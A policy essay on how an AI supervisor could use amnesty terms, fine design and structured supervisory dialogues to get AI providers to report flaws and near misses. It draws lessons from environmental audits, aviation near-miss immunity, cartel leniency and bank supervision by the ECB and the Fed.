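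In an invented example, a hidden flaw will cause €10 million of harm and would cost €6 million to repair. The supervisor sets the fine at €33.3 million, so that a firm that knows about the flaw and leaves it alone expects to pay 30 percent of that, or €10 million. That firm will choose the repair, as the supervisor intends. But a firm that has not looked expects to pay only 15 percent of the fine, or €5 million, which is less than the repair would cost. It is better off not looking, even if looking is free, and the public suffers €10 million of harm that a €6 million repair could have prevented.

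In principle, the remedy is to fine firms more if they did not look for flaws. If those firms were fined €66.7 million and the rest €33.3 million, both would expect to pay €10 million for an unrepaired flaw. A firm would then investigate whenever that cost less than €4 million, which is also what the public gains from the repair.

The supervisor often can't tell who has looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest going by how it found the problem. In their example, 70 percent of the investigating firms that get caught are caught through a revealing document, compared with 20 percent of the others. A fine of one and a third times the harm where there is a document, and eight times the harm where there is none, makes the expected fine equal to the harm for both kinds of firm. (The article prints the lower fine as one third of the harm, but the sums balance only with one and a third.)

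If inspectors found an AI provider's internal memo about a dangerous flaw, Pfaff and Sanchirico would lower the fine, because firms produce such memos when they look for problems. Many people would instead want a heavier fine because the company knew. Pfaff and Sanchirico also propose an extra penalty for problems that a firm would have fixed had it known about them. A provider that skipped a cheap standard test would then pay more than one that ran the test and didn't solve a problem that was expensive to fix.

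### Factories that audited themselves

The EPA had tried to ease firms' fear of their own audits with a policy issued in December 1995. A company that found a violation through systematic auditing could avoid all of the fine that reflected the gravity of the offence. To qualify, it had to report the violation within 10 days of finding it, before any government or private party prompted it, and correct the problem within 60 days. It also had to prevent a recurrence and cooperate. Companies without a systematic programme could get a 75 percent reduction in that part of the fine. The policy excluded repeated violations and any that had caused, or might cause, serious harm.

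The EPA did little to find out whether its widely discussed self-policing policy worked. According to *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, the agency's only formal evaluation was a voluntary survey in 1999 of a small number of companies that had used the policy. Most of them liked it, but the survey could not show why some plants reported violations and others did not.

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) examined the cases and found that the EPA's policy encouraged firms to look for violations and disclose them, but that these violations were minor compared with those uncovered by the agency's own inspections. Firms may have disclosed minor violations so that regulators would leave them alone, as the theory predicts. But violations that caused serious harm did not qualify for reduced penalties, which would have produced the same pattern even if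 firms were not acting strategically.

American states went further than the EPA, and their policies varied enough to compare. By 2000, 21 states had passed laws that limited the use of audit findings in court, and some also granted immunity. Guerrero and Innes tracked industries state by state from 1989 to 2003. Legal privilege for audits and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution and the number of government inspections, while more sweeping immunity raised both. They argue that firms have less reason to prevent pollution if they can confess and pay nothing. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, these states had set *r* too low. However, the states that chose sweeping immunity may have differed in other ways that affected pollution.

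Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that plants were more likely to use the EPA's policy to disclose violations if they had recently come under enforcement pressure or had immunity for what they disclosed. Part of the first effect may be selection, because regulators tend to focus on plants where they expect problems, and those plants have more to disclose. Still, the finding fits the theory that immunity works best when a company thinks it might be inspected. A grace period that suspends inspections as well as fines removes that possibility.

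### What pilots reported when they had immunity

Pilots can recognize a near miss with another aircraft without an audit, but they need a reason to report it to the authorities, especially if one of them broke a rule.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had encouraged voluntary reports of near-collisions since 1959 but believed that many pilots kept quiet for fear of punishment. FAA's *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) announced that, for one year, if anyone involved in a near-collision reported it, the agency would take no action against anyone involved, even if the report or a later investigation revealed a violation. The agency would also withhold their names from the public on written request. Pilots could outline the incident by radio and then mail a form free of charge.

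In December 1968 the FAA extended its offer of immunity for a year, and its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1968) described the reporting as successful. By late 1969 the agency had begun to act on the findings, and *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended the immunity to the end of 1971 so that the agency could measure whether its safety changes worked.

McKenzie and Shughart's *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety* gives an average of 1,620 reports a year from 1968 to 1971. In 1972, the first year without immunity, there were 231, a fall of 86 percent. Flying can't have become that much safer so quickly, so most of the fall must reflect a change in what people reported or what the agency counted.

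It is harder to say how much of the drop in reports was due to the loss of immunity. FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) shows that the agency cancelled its reporting form at the same time. Its computer records in later years also missed many reports from the field, so the 1972 figure may be too low. The circulars give no count for the years before 1968, so reporting under immunity cannot be compared with reporting before it.

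In its 1972 notice, the agency threatened no one and said it would still respond to reports with corrective rather than disciplinary action, but it no longer promised immunity. The AI Office's two promises to signatories of the Code of Practice differed in much the same way. If pilots reacted to the notice's wording, and not just to the missing form, company lawyers would probably react to the AI Office's wording too.

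The study also left pilots and other aviation groups resentful. They believed the FAA had failed to share the data and had manipulated or omitted some of it (Eisenbraun, 1980, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*). When the agency started a broader reporting programme in 1975, they did not take part. The FAA then brought in NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to receive and analyse the reports.

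The new system opened in 1976 with carefully drawn terms:

- A person had to report within five days, or give notice within five days and a full report within fifteen. The FAA then waived disciplinary action against everyone involved.
- NASA passed reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.
- In cases of recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, the FAA could not use the report, but it could punish people on evidence it had found independently.
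- NASA removed the names from all other reports, aiming to do so within 72 hours. Until then, its analysts could telephone the reporter with questions.

In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed abolishing the immunity, which the agency believed kept it from enforcing its rules properly. Pilots' organisations protested, and Bond settled for a compromise. Eisenbraun reports that aviation groups credited the system with safety benefits, while the FAA's responses were largely negative. Each side had an interest in its answer, so the problems the system uncovered are better evidence. In one case, reports that a runway was dangerously slippery when wet led a major airport to resurface it.

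### Denmark: secrecy as well as immunity

In 1997, freedom-of-information rules forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. Airlines complained, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to slides by the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). The slides mention no new punishments in those years, so publicity alone seems to have been enough to discourage reporting.

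The Danish parliament responded in 2001 by unanimously changing the law. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* describes the new system as compulsory, strictly non-punitive and strictly confidential. Pilots and air traffic controllers have immunity, and breaching the confidentiality of their reports is an offence. From August 2001 to July 2003, flight reports rose by more than 75 percent compared with the old system, according to a Danish paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency.

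Parliament changed several things at once, so the 75 percent does not measure the effect of immunity. The new system also made reporting a legal duty, and the authority introduced a new type of report. The comparison may also overstate the reform's effect if the scare of 1997 was still discouraging reports under the old system. Denmark does show that a supervisor can require reports while promising not to punish the people who file them.

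A Dutch case also suggests that prosecution can discourage reporting. Prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers after a 1998 incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, in which a Delta airliner had to abandon its take-off because another aircraft was crossing the runway. The court found the controllers partly to blame but did not punish them. According to Moxon, Europe's air traffic agency Eurocontrol still linked the case to a 50 percent fall in incident reports.

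### More reports or more discoveries?

A rise in reports does not prove that anyone has discovered a new problem, because people may be reporting trivial events or ones the authority already knew about. *Aviation Safety* (Moore 1987), a briefing for the US Congress, gives good reasons for this concern. An incident counted as a near-collision if the pilot believed it was one, however far apart the aircraft had been. The FAA found no statistical correlation between near-collision reports and actual collisions. In 1985, when reports were rising, there were 24 mid-air collisions, the second-lowest number in twenty years.

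A fall in reports can also mislead. After the government dismissed most of the country's air traffic controllers for striking in 1981, the FAA cited declining near-collision reports as evidence that flying was still safe. A consumer group obtained the original field reports from three of the agency's nine regions and found that a significant number had never reached the database. The agency later raised its counts from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984, and near-collision reports turned out to have been rising since the strike.

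GAO, the congressional audit office, also pointed out that the authorities know only about the near-collisions that people report, so the count is a weak guide to safety. McKenzie and Shughart add that the number of reports changes with attention from the press and Congress.

The fall from 1,620 to 231 is good evidence that the authorities lost sight of many events in 1972, but it doesn't show how much they had learned from the reports while they were getting them. The FAA's study of the first year of immunity, published in July 1969, showed the agency where to act. According to the chronology on the aviation site aiREFORM, most of the hazardous cases had occurred in crowded airspace near large airports, where aircraft directed by controllers mixed with others flying by sight.

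Reports can also stop revealing anything new. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Voluntary Pilot Report of Near Mid-Air ("Near-Miss") Collision* ended an earlier American reporting scheme in 1959, three years after it began, because the Board expected further reports only to repeat earlier ones.

An AI supervisor could test whether an amnesty brings problems to light by comparing providers' reports with the problems that outsiders find. Suppose independent researchers find 20 serious flaws before the amnesty, of which providers had already reported 5, and another 20 after it, of which providers had already reported 12. The share rises from 25 to 60 percent, which suggests that providers are disclosing more of the flaws that exist. The samples would be small, and researchers may look for different flaws from those providers find, but the share would still be more informative than a count of reports,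 because trivial reports would raise the count without raising the share.

### Cartels: paying the first to confess

Cartel cases offer firmer evidence that leniency uncovers hidden violations, since a confession can expose a secret agreement that the authorities then prosecute. Under the American leniency programme for price-fixing cartels, only the first member to confess can escape prosecution, so each member has to worry that another will confess first.

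Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) examined twenty years of American cartel prosecutions, before and after the government made its leniency programme much more generous in 1993. Because nobody can count undiscovered cartels, a rise in discoveries could mean either that authorities are catching more of them or that there are more to catch. Miller's model separates the rate at which companies form cartels from the rate at which authorities detect them, and implies that changes in each affect discoveries differently over time. The data fitted the pattern expected if leniency improves both detection and deterrence, in which discoveries jump when leniency begins and then fall below their old level as companies form fewer cartels.

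The estimates still depend on the model and on the assumption that nothing else important changed around 1993. They support leniency only when those who do not confess are punished heavily. An AI provider that conceals a bad test result has no fellow conspirator who might confess first, but its employees, customers and outside testers may know about the result. A supervisor can put some pressure on the provider to report quickly by giving the full discount only if it reports before anyone else does.

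### When firms may leave a problem off the books

Indian banking offers a clear warning about forbearance. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Reserve Bank of India let banks restructure loans to companies in temporary difficulty without classifying the loans as bad, so the banks could set aside less money against losses. Chari, Jain and Kulkarni's *The Unholy Trinity* (2021) matched banks with the firms that borrowed from them and found that troubled banks had used the concession to shield borrowers that were unlikely ever to repay. Where failing firms were common, lending also shifted from healthy firms towards the weakest ones.

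The central bank ended the concession in 2015, and its supervisors examined the banks' loan books in an Asset Quality Review. Banks then had to recognise a large volume of bad loans they had been reporting as sound. Some of those loans would have gone bad anyway, because growth had slowed and several heavily indebted industries were struggling. But forbearance meant the bad loans were discovered later, and in the meantime banks lent more to firms that could not repay.

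India's rules allowed banks to call a doubtful loan sound, so the banks did not need to lie in the ordinary sense. An AI supervisor would repeat the mistake if it let providers describe a safety evaluation as complete when they had run only half the tests. It would do far better to let them report the evaluation as "incomplete, due in March" and waive the fine.

The US Food and Drug Administration made a different concession to makers of some medical devices. Its alternative summary reporting programme let them send periodic summaries of well-known malfunctions and injuries instead of reporting each one separately, which saved paperwork. The agency received the summaries, but they did not appear in the public database that doctors and researchers searched for signs of trouble. The agency ended the programme in 2019, after journalists drew attention to it, and published the old data.

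The regulator must have seen at least some of what was in those summaries, so this is weaker evidence of concealment than the Indian case. The damage was to outside scrutiny, because a surgeon who looked up a device would have seen a reassuringly short list. Summaries also leave out details that nobody thought important at the time, such as the software version or what the user was doing. If an AI supervisor lets providers report common failures in bulk, it should keep the right to call for individual cases and tell the public that the bulk reports exist.

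### Terms a supervisor could offer

A starting point is Kaplow and Shavell's rule that the penalty for a reported problem should be reduced more when the authority would be less likely to learn of it otherwise. They apply the rule to confessions too, recommending a large reduction when the police have little evidence and a small one once they have a strong case. An AI near miss may leave no trace outside the company, so the supervisor should forgive it completely and keep the reporting form short. An incident that has put people in hospital will probably come out anyway, so a small reduction is enough.

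The table sets out terms based on this and on the evidence from other industries. Supervisors cannot yet impose fines during a grace period, so a supervisor that offers "no fine" is promising not to impose one when it can.

| What the provider does | What the supervisor offers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a near miss within five working days | No fine, and no publication of the provider's name | Outsiders would rarely find out |
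| Reports a bad test result with a date for the repair | No fine if the repair is on time | A provider that looks should not fare worse than one that doesn't |
| Reports a serious incident promptly | A reduced fine | The incident would probably surface anyway, and a full pardon weakens prevention |
| Reports after a researcher or journalist has exposed the problem | Little or no reduction | The supervisor learns less, and others should want to be first |
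| Skips a standard safety test | A higher fine than for running the test and reporting a bad result | Ignorance should not be the cheap option |
| Conceals a problem, misleads the supervisor or destroys records | No leniency | Otherwise silence is as safe as a report |

The last row is the hardest to make credible without powers. But on the first day of the grace period, a supervisor can announce that it will formally ask every provider about incidents and bad test results during the period on the first day of enforcement, when a false answer can bring a fine. If the fine is €15 million and the chance of exposure is 10 percent, concealing a problem again has an expected cost of €1.5 million, compared with €0.5 million for reporting it early. Lawyers would need to check that the supervisor may ask about events before its powers began, and that companies have no right to refuse on grounds of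 self-incrimination.

The EPA's ten-day deadline ran from the discovery of a violation, which gave companies a reason not to investigate a suspicion. The deadline could instead run from when an employee first raises the concern in writing, but then employees may feel pressure not to put concerns in writing. It might be better to accept a two-line notice when a company first suspects a violation and allow more time for the full account, much as NASA did.

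Giving a provider extra time to fix a problem does little harm to what the supervisor learns, as long as the provider states what is wrong, what it is doing in the meantime and when it will finish. The supervisor can then check whether the provider did what it promised by that date. Even if the supervisor waives the fine, it should always require the provider to fix the problem.

The supervisor also has to say what it will do with a report. The FAA could still punish recklessness using evidence it had found separately. An AI supervisor could likewise agree not to use a provider's report to fine that provider, while remaining free to act on its own test results or a complaint. The European Commission left this question open for signatories of the Code. A supervisor can settle it with a one-paragraph statement, although it can waive only its own fines and can't protect a provider from a customer's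 lawsuit.

A body without the power to punish might be better suited to receive the most sensitive reports, as NASA was for pilots. In AI, this could be a public testing institute that shares the technical lesson but withholds the reporter's name, except in cases of crime or immediate danger. The supervisor would lose some detail and, like the FAA, might come to resent the arrangement.

### How far this carries over to a few AI providers

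The strongest evidence on immunity comes from pilots, the group least like AI providers. Pilots report events that lasted a few seconds and could have killed them. NASA could keep a pilot anonymous by removing the name, because there were thousands of other pilots. But only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, so a description of an incident will often identify the company even without its name. Confidentiality for AI providers therefore has to depend on rules about who may read the reports, as it does in Denmark.

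Factories are a closer match for AI companies because they too must investigate before they can report anything, and because managers and lawyers decide whether to disclose. The evidence from factories favours limited immunity backed by inspections. It also gives reason to worry that companies may disclose only their smaller problems.

Kaplow and Shavell note that the cost of processing reports can outweigh the benefits when there are many minor offences, such as illegal left turns. An AI supervisor that receives only forty reports a year does not face that volume, and can read all of them closely and telephone every company.

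Pfaff and Sanchirico's schemes require the regulator to know how much more likely a firm is to get caught once it has looked for problems. They suggest asking the industry, because they think firms have little reason to lie about such general matters when each answer is only one of many and may never affect the firm that gives it. But an AI provider that is one of five knows that its answer will shape its own treatment. AI supervisors therefore can't work out the precise fines in Pfaff and Sanchirico's examples, though they can still follow the principle that testing should never leave a provider worse off.

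With so few companies, a supervisor can't expect to prove statistically that its amnesty worked. A jump from three reports to nine might come from a single provider with a new head of safety. Fear of punishment is also only one reason problems go unreported, as the many doctors who never report drug reactions show. An amnesty won't help if a provider has no system for noticing incidents. The supervisor can check for this by asking each provider who noticed the problem behind each of its last three reports, who decided to send the report, and how many days passed in between.

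## Running supervisory dialogues, with lessons from banking

A supervisor that asks such questions only once learns little, because it can't tell whether an answer is unusual or whether the provider later did what it said. It learns more from a supervisory dialogue, in which it asks every provider the same questions, puts its findings in writing and checks back later. Bank supervisors have long worked this way, sometimes on new subjects where neither they nor the banks had good data.

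### The bank supervisor's cycle

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises about 110 of the largest banks in the euro area and reviews each one every year through the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process. A team of ECB staff and national officials studies the bank's business model, its governance, the risks to its capital, and its ability to pay customers who withdraw their money. The team scores the bank from 1 (best) to 4 and discusses the result with its managers. The ECB can then require the bank to hold more capital or to fix a weakness by a certain date.

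For a new subject, an AI supervisor could follow much the same cycle as a bank supervisor:

1. Send every firm the same questions.
2. Have each firm assess itself and attach evidence.
3. Compare the answers across firms.
4. Examine a few firms closely.
5. Give each firm its findings in writing, with deadlines.
6. Check whether the firm has fixed the problem.
7. Escalate if it hasn't, first to the firm's board and then to formal measures.

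In an invented example, a supervisor asks five AI providers when they finished testing their latest model for cyberattack skills and who could have stopped its release. The supervisor also asks them to rate their own process.

| Provider | Tests finished | Who could stop the release | Own rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 days before release | Safety board | Adequate |
| B | 9 days before release | Chief executive | Needs work |
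| C | 14 days before release | Safety board | Adequate |
| D | 6 days after release | Head of product | Strong |
| E | No answer | No answer | Strong |

Provider D's answer might have sounded reasonable in a separate meeting, but it stands out next to the others, as does D's high rating of itself. The supervisor should look closely at D and ask E again. It should also check one of A, B and C at random, because a provider that lies well will look like A. Provider B was the most critical of itself, and the supervisor should avoid punishing it for that with extra work.

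A supervisor without investigatory powers can do most of this. It will struggle with the close examination if a provider refuses to open its files, and it has few formal ways to escalate.

### How the ECB asked banks about climate risk

In November 2020 the ECB published a guide with 13 expectations about how banks should manage climate and environmental risks, such as floods that damage the houses behind their mortgages. The guide was not binding. Over the next five years the ECB went through the whole cycle, and its own reports give these figures:

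| When | What the ECB did | Banks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Asked banks to assess themselves against the guide | 112 | Banks judged about 90 percent of their practices to be only partly in line with it, or not at all |
| First half of 2022 | Ran a climate stress test | 104 | About 60 percent had no framework for climate stress tests |
| 2022 | Reviewed banks' practices in detail | 186, of which 107 were large | 96 percent had blind spots in identifying the risks |
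| 2023 and 2024 | Set deadlines for each bank, the last at the end of 2024 | All the large banks | Some banks missed the early deadlines and received binding decisions |
| From November 2025 | Imposed penalties | ABANCA, then Crédit Agricole | €187,650 and €7,551,050 |

The banks were remarkably frank in 2021, probably in part because they had nothing to lose by it. Their reassuring answers deserved the most suspicion. About half the banks expected climate and environmental risks to affect them materially within three to five years, and the ECB found flaws in the risk assessments of all the banks that claimed not to be exposed. An AI supervisor could expect similar flaws in the assessments of a provider that reports no dangerous capabilities, and should ask how thoroughly the provider looked for them.

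The ECB called the 2022 stress test a learning exercise for both banks and supervisors. All the banks answered a questionnaire about their methods and supplied figures that the ECB could compare, such as how much of their income came from high-emission industries. Only 41 also had to project their losses under several scenarios. The projected losses totaled about €70 billion, which the ECB believed was too low because the banks' data and models were crude. The ECB did not use the results directly to set capital requirements.

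Jones Day's *ECB Sanctions for Failure to Comply With Climate Stress Tests* (2026) explains that the ECB does not directly punish a bank for a bad stress test result, but can act if the bank sends its information late or ignores a requirement. An AI supervisor could treat safety tests the same way, punishing a provider for failing to submit a result but not for a bad result.

In the detailed review, published in November 2022, the ECB checked what banks did as well as what they had written down. It found that 85 percent had at least basic practices in most areas, but more than half had not put them into effect properly. The ECB then sent each large bank a list of its shortcomings, 25 on average, with dates for fixing them. Banks had until March 2023 to assess their risks fully. By the end of 2023 they had to include these risks in their governance, strategy and risk management, and by the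 end of 2024 they had to meet the remaining expectations.

When banks missed the deadlines, the ECB turned the expectations into binding requirements, with penalties for each day of delay. In November 2025 it announced a €187,650 penalty for ABANCA, a Spanish bank that had not properly assessed which climate and environmental risks were material to it (ECB, 2025). The latest penalty, announced on 13 February 2026, was €7,551,050 for Crédit Agricole, for the same failing (ECB, 2026). The French bank had missed its deadline of 31 May 2024 and remained in breach for 75 days, so it was charged about €100,700 a day.

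The ECB penalised both banks for not having found out whether they were exposed to floods or polluting industries, not for the exposure itself. This fits Pfaff and Sanchirico's argument that a firm should not gain by failing to look.

The programme changed what banks reported. By 2024 more than 90 percent considered themselves materially exposed, compared with about half in 2021. Some of the rise may come from new EU disclosure rules, and some banks may simply have learned which answer the ECB expected. The figure also doesn't show that banks lend more prudently.

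The programme is an imperfect model for an AI grace period because the ECB had investigatory powers from the beginning. It could demand documents from banks even while its expectations were voluntary. During its year without powers, the AI Office could have asked similar questions but could not have compelled answers.

The programme was also slow. Five years passed between the guide and the first penalty, and Crédit Agricole's penalty came 20 months after the missed deadline. An AI provider may replace its leading model several times in that period. In a twelve-month grace period, a supervisor could send its questions in the first month, compare the answers in the third, finish its close examinations by the fifth and issue findings in the sixth. It would then have six months to check the fixes and escalate before its enforcement powers begin.

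### Silicon Valley Bank: many findings, little escalation

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023, a day after its customers withdrew more than $40 billion. The Federal Reserve, which helps supervise American banks, had been writing to the bank about its weaknesses for years. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led a review of the failure and published it on 28 April 2023.

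When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Its assets had grown from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021, and supervision had not kept up. In late 2021 supervisors issued six findings on how the bank managed its liquidity (its ability to meet withdrawals), but still rated its liquidity satisfactory. The bank had broken its own limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017, but supervisors issued no finding about how it modelled that risk until November 2022.

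In August 2022, supervisors downgraded the bank's governance rating and began to prepare an agreement that would have committed it to fixing its problems. The bank failed seven months later, before they had delivered the agreement.

Barr concluded that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was, and had done too little to get the weaknesses they did find fixed quickly. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on firms and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. These accounts should be read with some caution, because the Fed was investigating itself and Barr had favoured stricter supervision before the failure, though the dates and the number of findings do not depend on his opinions.

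Michelle Bowman, who later took over Barr's post, has argued that American examiners pay too much attention to procedure and too little to basic financial risks. Her view implies that the bank needed better-chosen findings more than tougher supervisors. The two diagnoses are compatible, because a bank with 31 open findings can work hard on 29 and neglect the two that will cause it to fail.

AI supervisors could easily end up in the same position. If an office with 38 specialists gave each of ten providers 25 findings, the average in the ECB's climate letters, it would have 250 to follow up. With a limit of three serious findings per provider, it would have at most 30, about what a small office can check properly. It could list lesser concerns separately and not follow them up.

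The ECB (2025) described a new tiered approach in which supervisors' effort in following up a finding depends on the severity of the risk. Starling Insights, a publication on bank governance and supervision, reported that the ECB would review its outstanding measures starting in October 2026, sorting them by severity, age and relevance so it could drop or simplify those with little impact.

Ranking the findings does not ensure that anyone acts on them. The ECB (2026) wrote in an August newsletter that supervisors "may consider escalating" when a bank fails to fix a problem adequately and in time. This leaves room for judgement. In Silicon Valley Bank's case, Fed supervisors used similar discretion to wait, and staff felt they had to justify acting. An AI supervisor could instead require officials to justify waiting. If a serious finding were still open 30 days after its deadline, the case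 would go to the head of the office, who would have to either escalate it or sign a written reason for not doing so.

### The AI Office's dialogues and the Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office talked to providers in two settings during the EU's grace period, one of which was its technical compliance dialogues with individual providers. The European Commission describes these dialogues as a way to assess compliance, answer providers' questions and help them improve. These aims can conflict. A provider that wants advice has to describe its problems to the office that may later fine it for them, and an official who has recommended a safeguard may be slow to conclude that it doesn't work.

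The Commission's public account of the dialogues does not give the number of meetings, the companies that took part or the subjects on which they fell short. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, calls the approach during the grace period "very cooperative". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, saw this approach directly, but companies may also find a supervisor cooperative when it asks nothing difficult. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began.

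The other setting is the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and where companies that signed the Code of Practice discuss with the Office how to apply the Code. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 companies have signed the whole Code, from Amazon, Google and OpenAI to small European developers such as Pleias, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta has not signed, so the taskforce leaves out one of the largest developers.

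The Taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, two weeks before the grace period ended, and CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* summarizes it briefly. The AI Office explained how providers can learn about risks from the way people use a model after release, which may differ from what testers expected. It also described a copyright measure under which rights holders should be able to find out about the web crawlers that collect training data.

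The most revealing item concerned "marginal-risk" clauses in providers' safety frameworks. If a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe model, these clauses let a provider argue that its own model adds little danger and go ahead with capabilities it would otherwise have held back. If every provider has one, each can cite another's release as justification. The AI Office told the companies to use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

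A group meeting suits this kind of message, because every company hears the same interpretation and knows that its competitors have heard it too. The Taskforce has also dealt with forecasts of what models will be able to do. But a company is unlikely to describe a failed safety test in front of its competitors. After the July meeting, the AI Office could usefully have asked each provider in private whether it had ever relied on its marginal-risk clause, or come close to doing so.

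The public can read the Taskforce's rules of procedure and its list of members, and summaries like CADE's give the topics. These documents do not show which companies objected to what, or whether any company changed its framework afterwards.

### Access, data and staff compared with a bank supervisor

| | ECB, for large banks | AI Office, August 2025 to August 2026 | AI Office, since August 2026 |
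|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Can demand them | Notifications, model reports and what providers volunteered | Can demand them |
| Direct examination | Inspections at the bank | Only with the provider's consent | Can request access to a model, including its source code |
| Regular data | The same detailed forms from every bank, usually each quarter | Reports largely in each provider's own terms | Still no equivalent of the banks' forms |
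| Promises made in a dialogue | Can impose binding requirements | Depend on the provider's goodwill | Can make some commitments binding |

The change in the last row matters in practice. According to Lawfare, the AI Office can now open a "structured dialogue" before it orders a provider to take action, and if the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Before August 2026, a provider could promise better security and quietly drop the plan two months later.

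In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a similar figure that month, 36, for the evaluation unit. By late September the safety unit had about 40 people, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

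The Commission has also proposed 38 additional posts, separate from the 38 people already in the safety team. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, wrote as if the expansion were already under way, but Soares notes that the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the two teams, the total would be 110, which is 50 fewer than Pour Demain recommended.

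The ECB has well over a thousand people working on bank supervision, and the national authorities in its joint teams have many more, but it also supervises far more firms than the AI Office does. It has roughly ten people of its own per large bank. If ten providers have models with systemic risk, the AI Office has about four safety specialists for each. The gap per firm is therefore smaller than the totals suggest, although the AI Office's specialists also have to write guidance and run evaluations.

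The difference in data may matter more. An ECB analyst can compare 110 banks in an afternoon because they all fill in the same forms. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that AI providers, by contrast, decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of these choices, which would make them visible without telling providers how to decide.

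A supervisor could start more modestly, with a standard two-page form on which every provider enters dates, test names and decisions for each new model. The supervisor needs no legal power to ask for this, and it can learn something even from a box left blank. But the form won't show whether the entries are true. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes a November open letter in which The Future Society, Pour Demain and others argue that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as how much computation a provider used.

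### An agenda and a record for one meeting

What a supervisor learns from a dialogue depends largely on who attends. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out four roles that a provider must assign under the Code: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. A supervisor should ask for the risk owner, who manages the work that creates the risk, and for someone from assurance, who checks that the safeguards work. If their accounts differ, the supervisor has learned something that a written report would probably not have shown. The company's lawyers and lobbyists can attend, but the supervisor should ask for answers from the people who did the work.

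The supervisor should bring a lead official, a technical specialist and a note-taker. It should send its standard questions two weeks ahead but not reveal which test it will examine in detail, so that the provider can't rehearse only that one. The following agenda takes two hours.

| Time | Subject | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Terms | Does everyone understand how the supervisor may use today's answers? |
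| 0:05 | Earlier findings | What can you show us that proves the repair works? |
| 0:20 | Last release | Who approved it, on what date, and which test result would have stopped it? |
| 0:45 | One test in detail | Can you open the records of this test and take us through them? |
| 1:15 | Bad news | Which result or near miss has worried your staff most since we last met? |
| 1:30 | Next model | What do you expect it to do that the current one can't, and when will you test for it? |
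| 1:40 | Officials confer alone | |
| 1:50 | Provisional findings | Have we got any facts wrong? |

The questions require a date, a name or a document wherever possible, because every company would give the same answer to "Do you take cyber risks seriously?" The request for bad news is the exception, and some providers will reply that nothing worried anyone. The supervisor should record that reply too and later compare it with what researchers and journalists find.

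The record should separate what the provider told the officials, what it showed them and what they tested themselves. A reader a year later can then see how far to trust each point. For the invented Provider D, which finished its cyberattack tests after release, part of the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Told | Tests finished six days after release because the computers were busy with another project |
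| Shown | Test log with dates, but no release approval |
| Tested by the supervisor | Nothing |
| Finding | Provider D released the model without complete results on cyberattack skills |
| Grade | Serious |
| Repair | The head of safety must approve completed results before any release |
| Proof of repair | The signed approval and test log for the next release |
| Deadline | 30 April, or the next release if that comes first |
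| If D misses the deadline | Letter to the board within a week; after 30 days, the head of the office decides on further steps |

The supervisor should send the record to the provider within a few days, while people still remember what they said, and allow a week or two for correcting factual errors. The supervisor should keep both the original and the corrected version. If "released the model without complete results" has become "could further strengthen its release process", a later reader should be able to see who asked for the change.

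Without enforcement powers, the supervisor has only mild ways to escalate. A letter to the board can still help, because directors may not know what the product team has done. The supervisor can also alert another authority that has powers, or put the provider at the top of its list for formal requests when the grace period ends. Providers will take these steps more seriously if they know when that is.

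### Do private dialogues lead to capture?

Critics of this approach worry about capture, in which a supervisor comes to serve the firms it oversees. An official will find it hard to write a severe finding about a company if they meet the same few engineers there every month, depend on their goodwill for information and may hope for a job there. Because the meetings are private, outsiders can't tell whether this has happened.

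Banking offers reasons to take the worry seriously. After the 2008 financial crisis, the finance professor David Beim studied the culture of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found staff who deferred too much to the banks they supervised. One told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job. Hungary's proposal to place EU safety teams inside AI labs, which Martino Lena mentions, would give supervisors much better access, but it would also expose them to the same risk of capture as the New York Fed's staff.

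Asking every provider the same questions gives some protection against favouritism, because if an official goes easy on one company, colleagues comparing the answers can see what is missing. Lawfare recommended that the AI Office ask all signatories how they were meeting their commitments, though mainly to set a baseline and find gaps early. The questions may still be too gentle, so the supervisor should publish them and let outside researchers suggest better ones.

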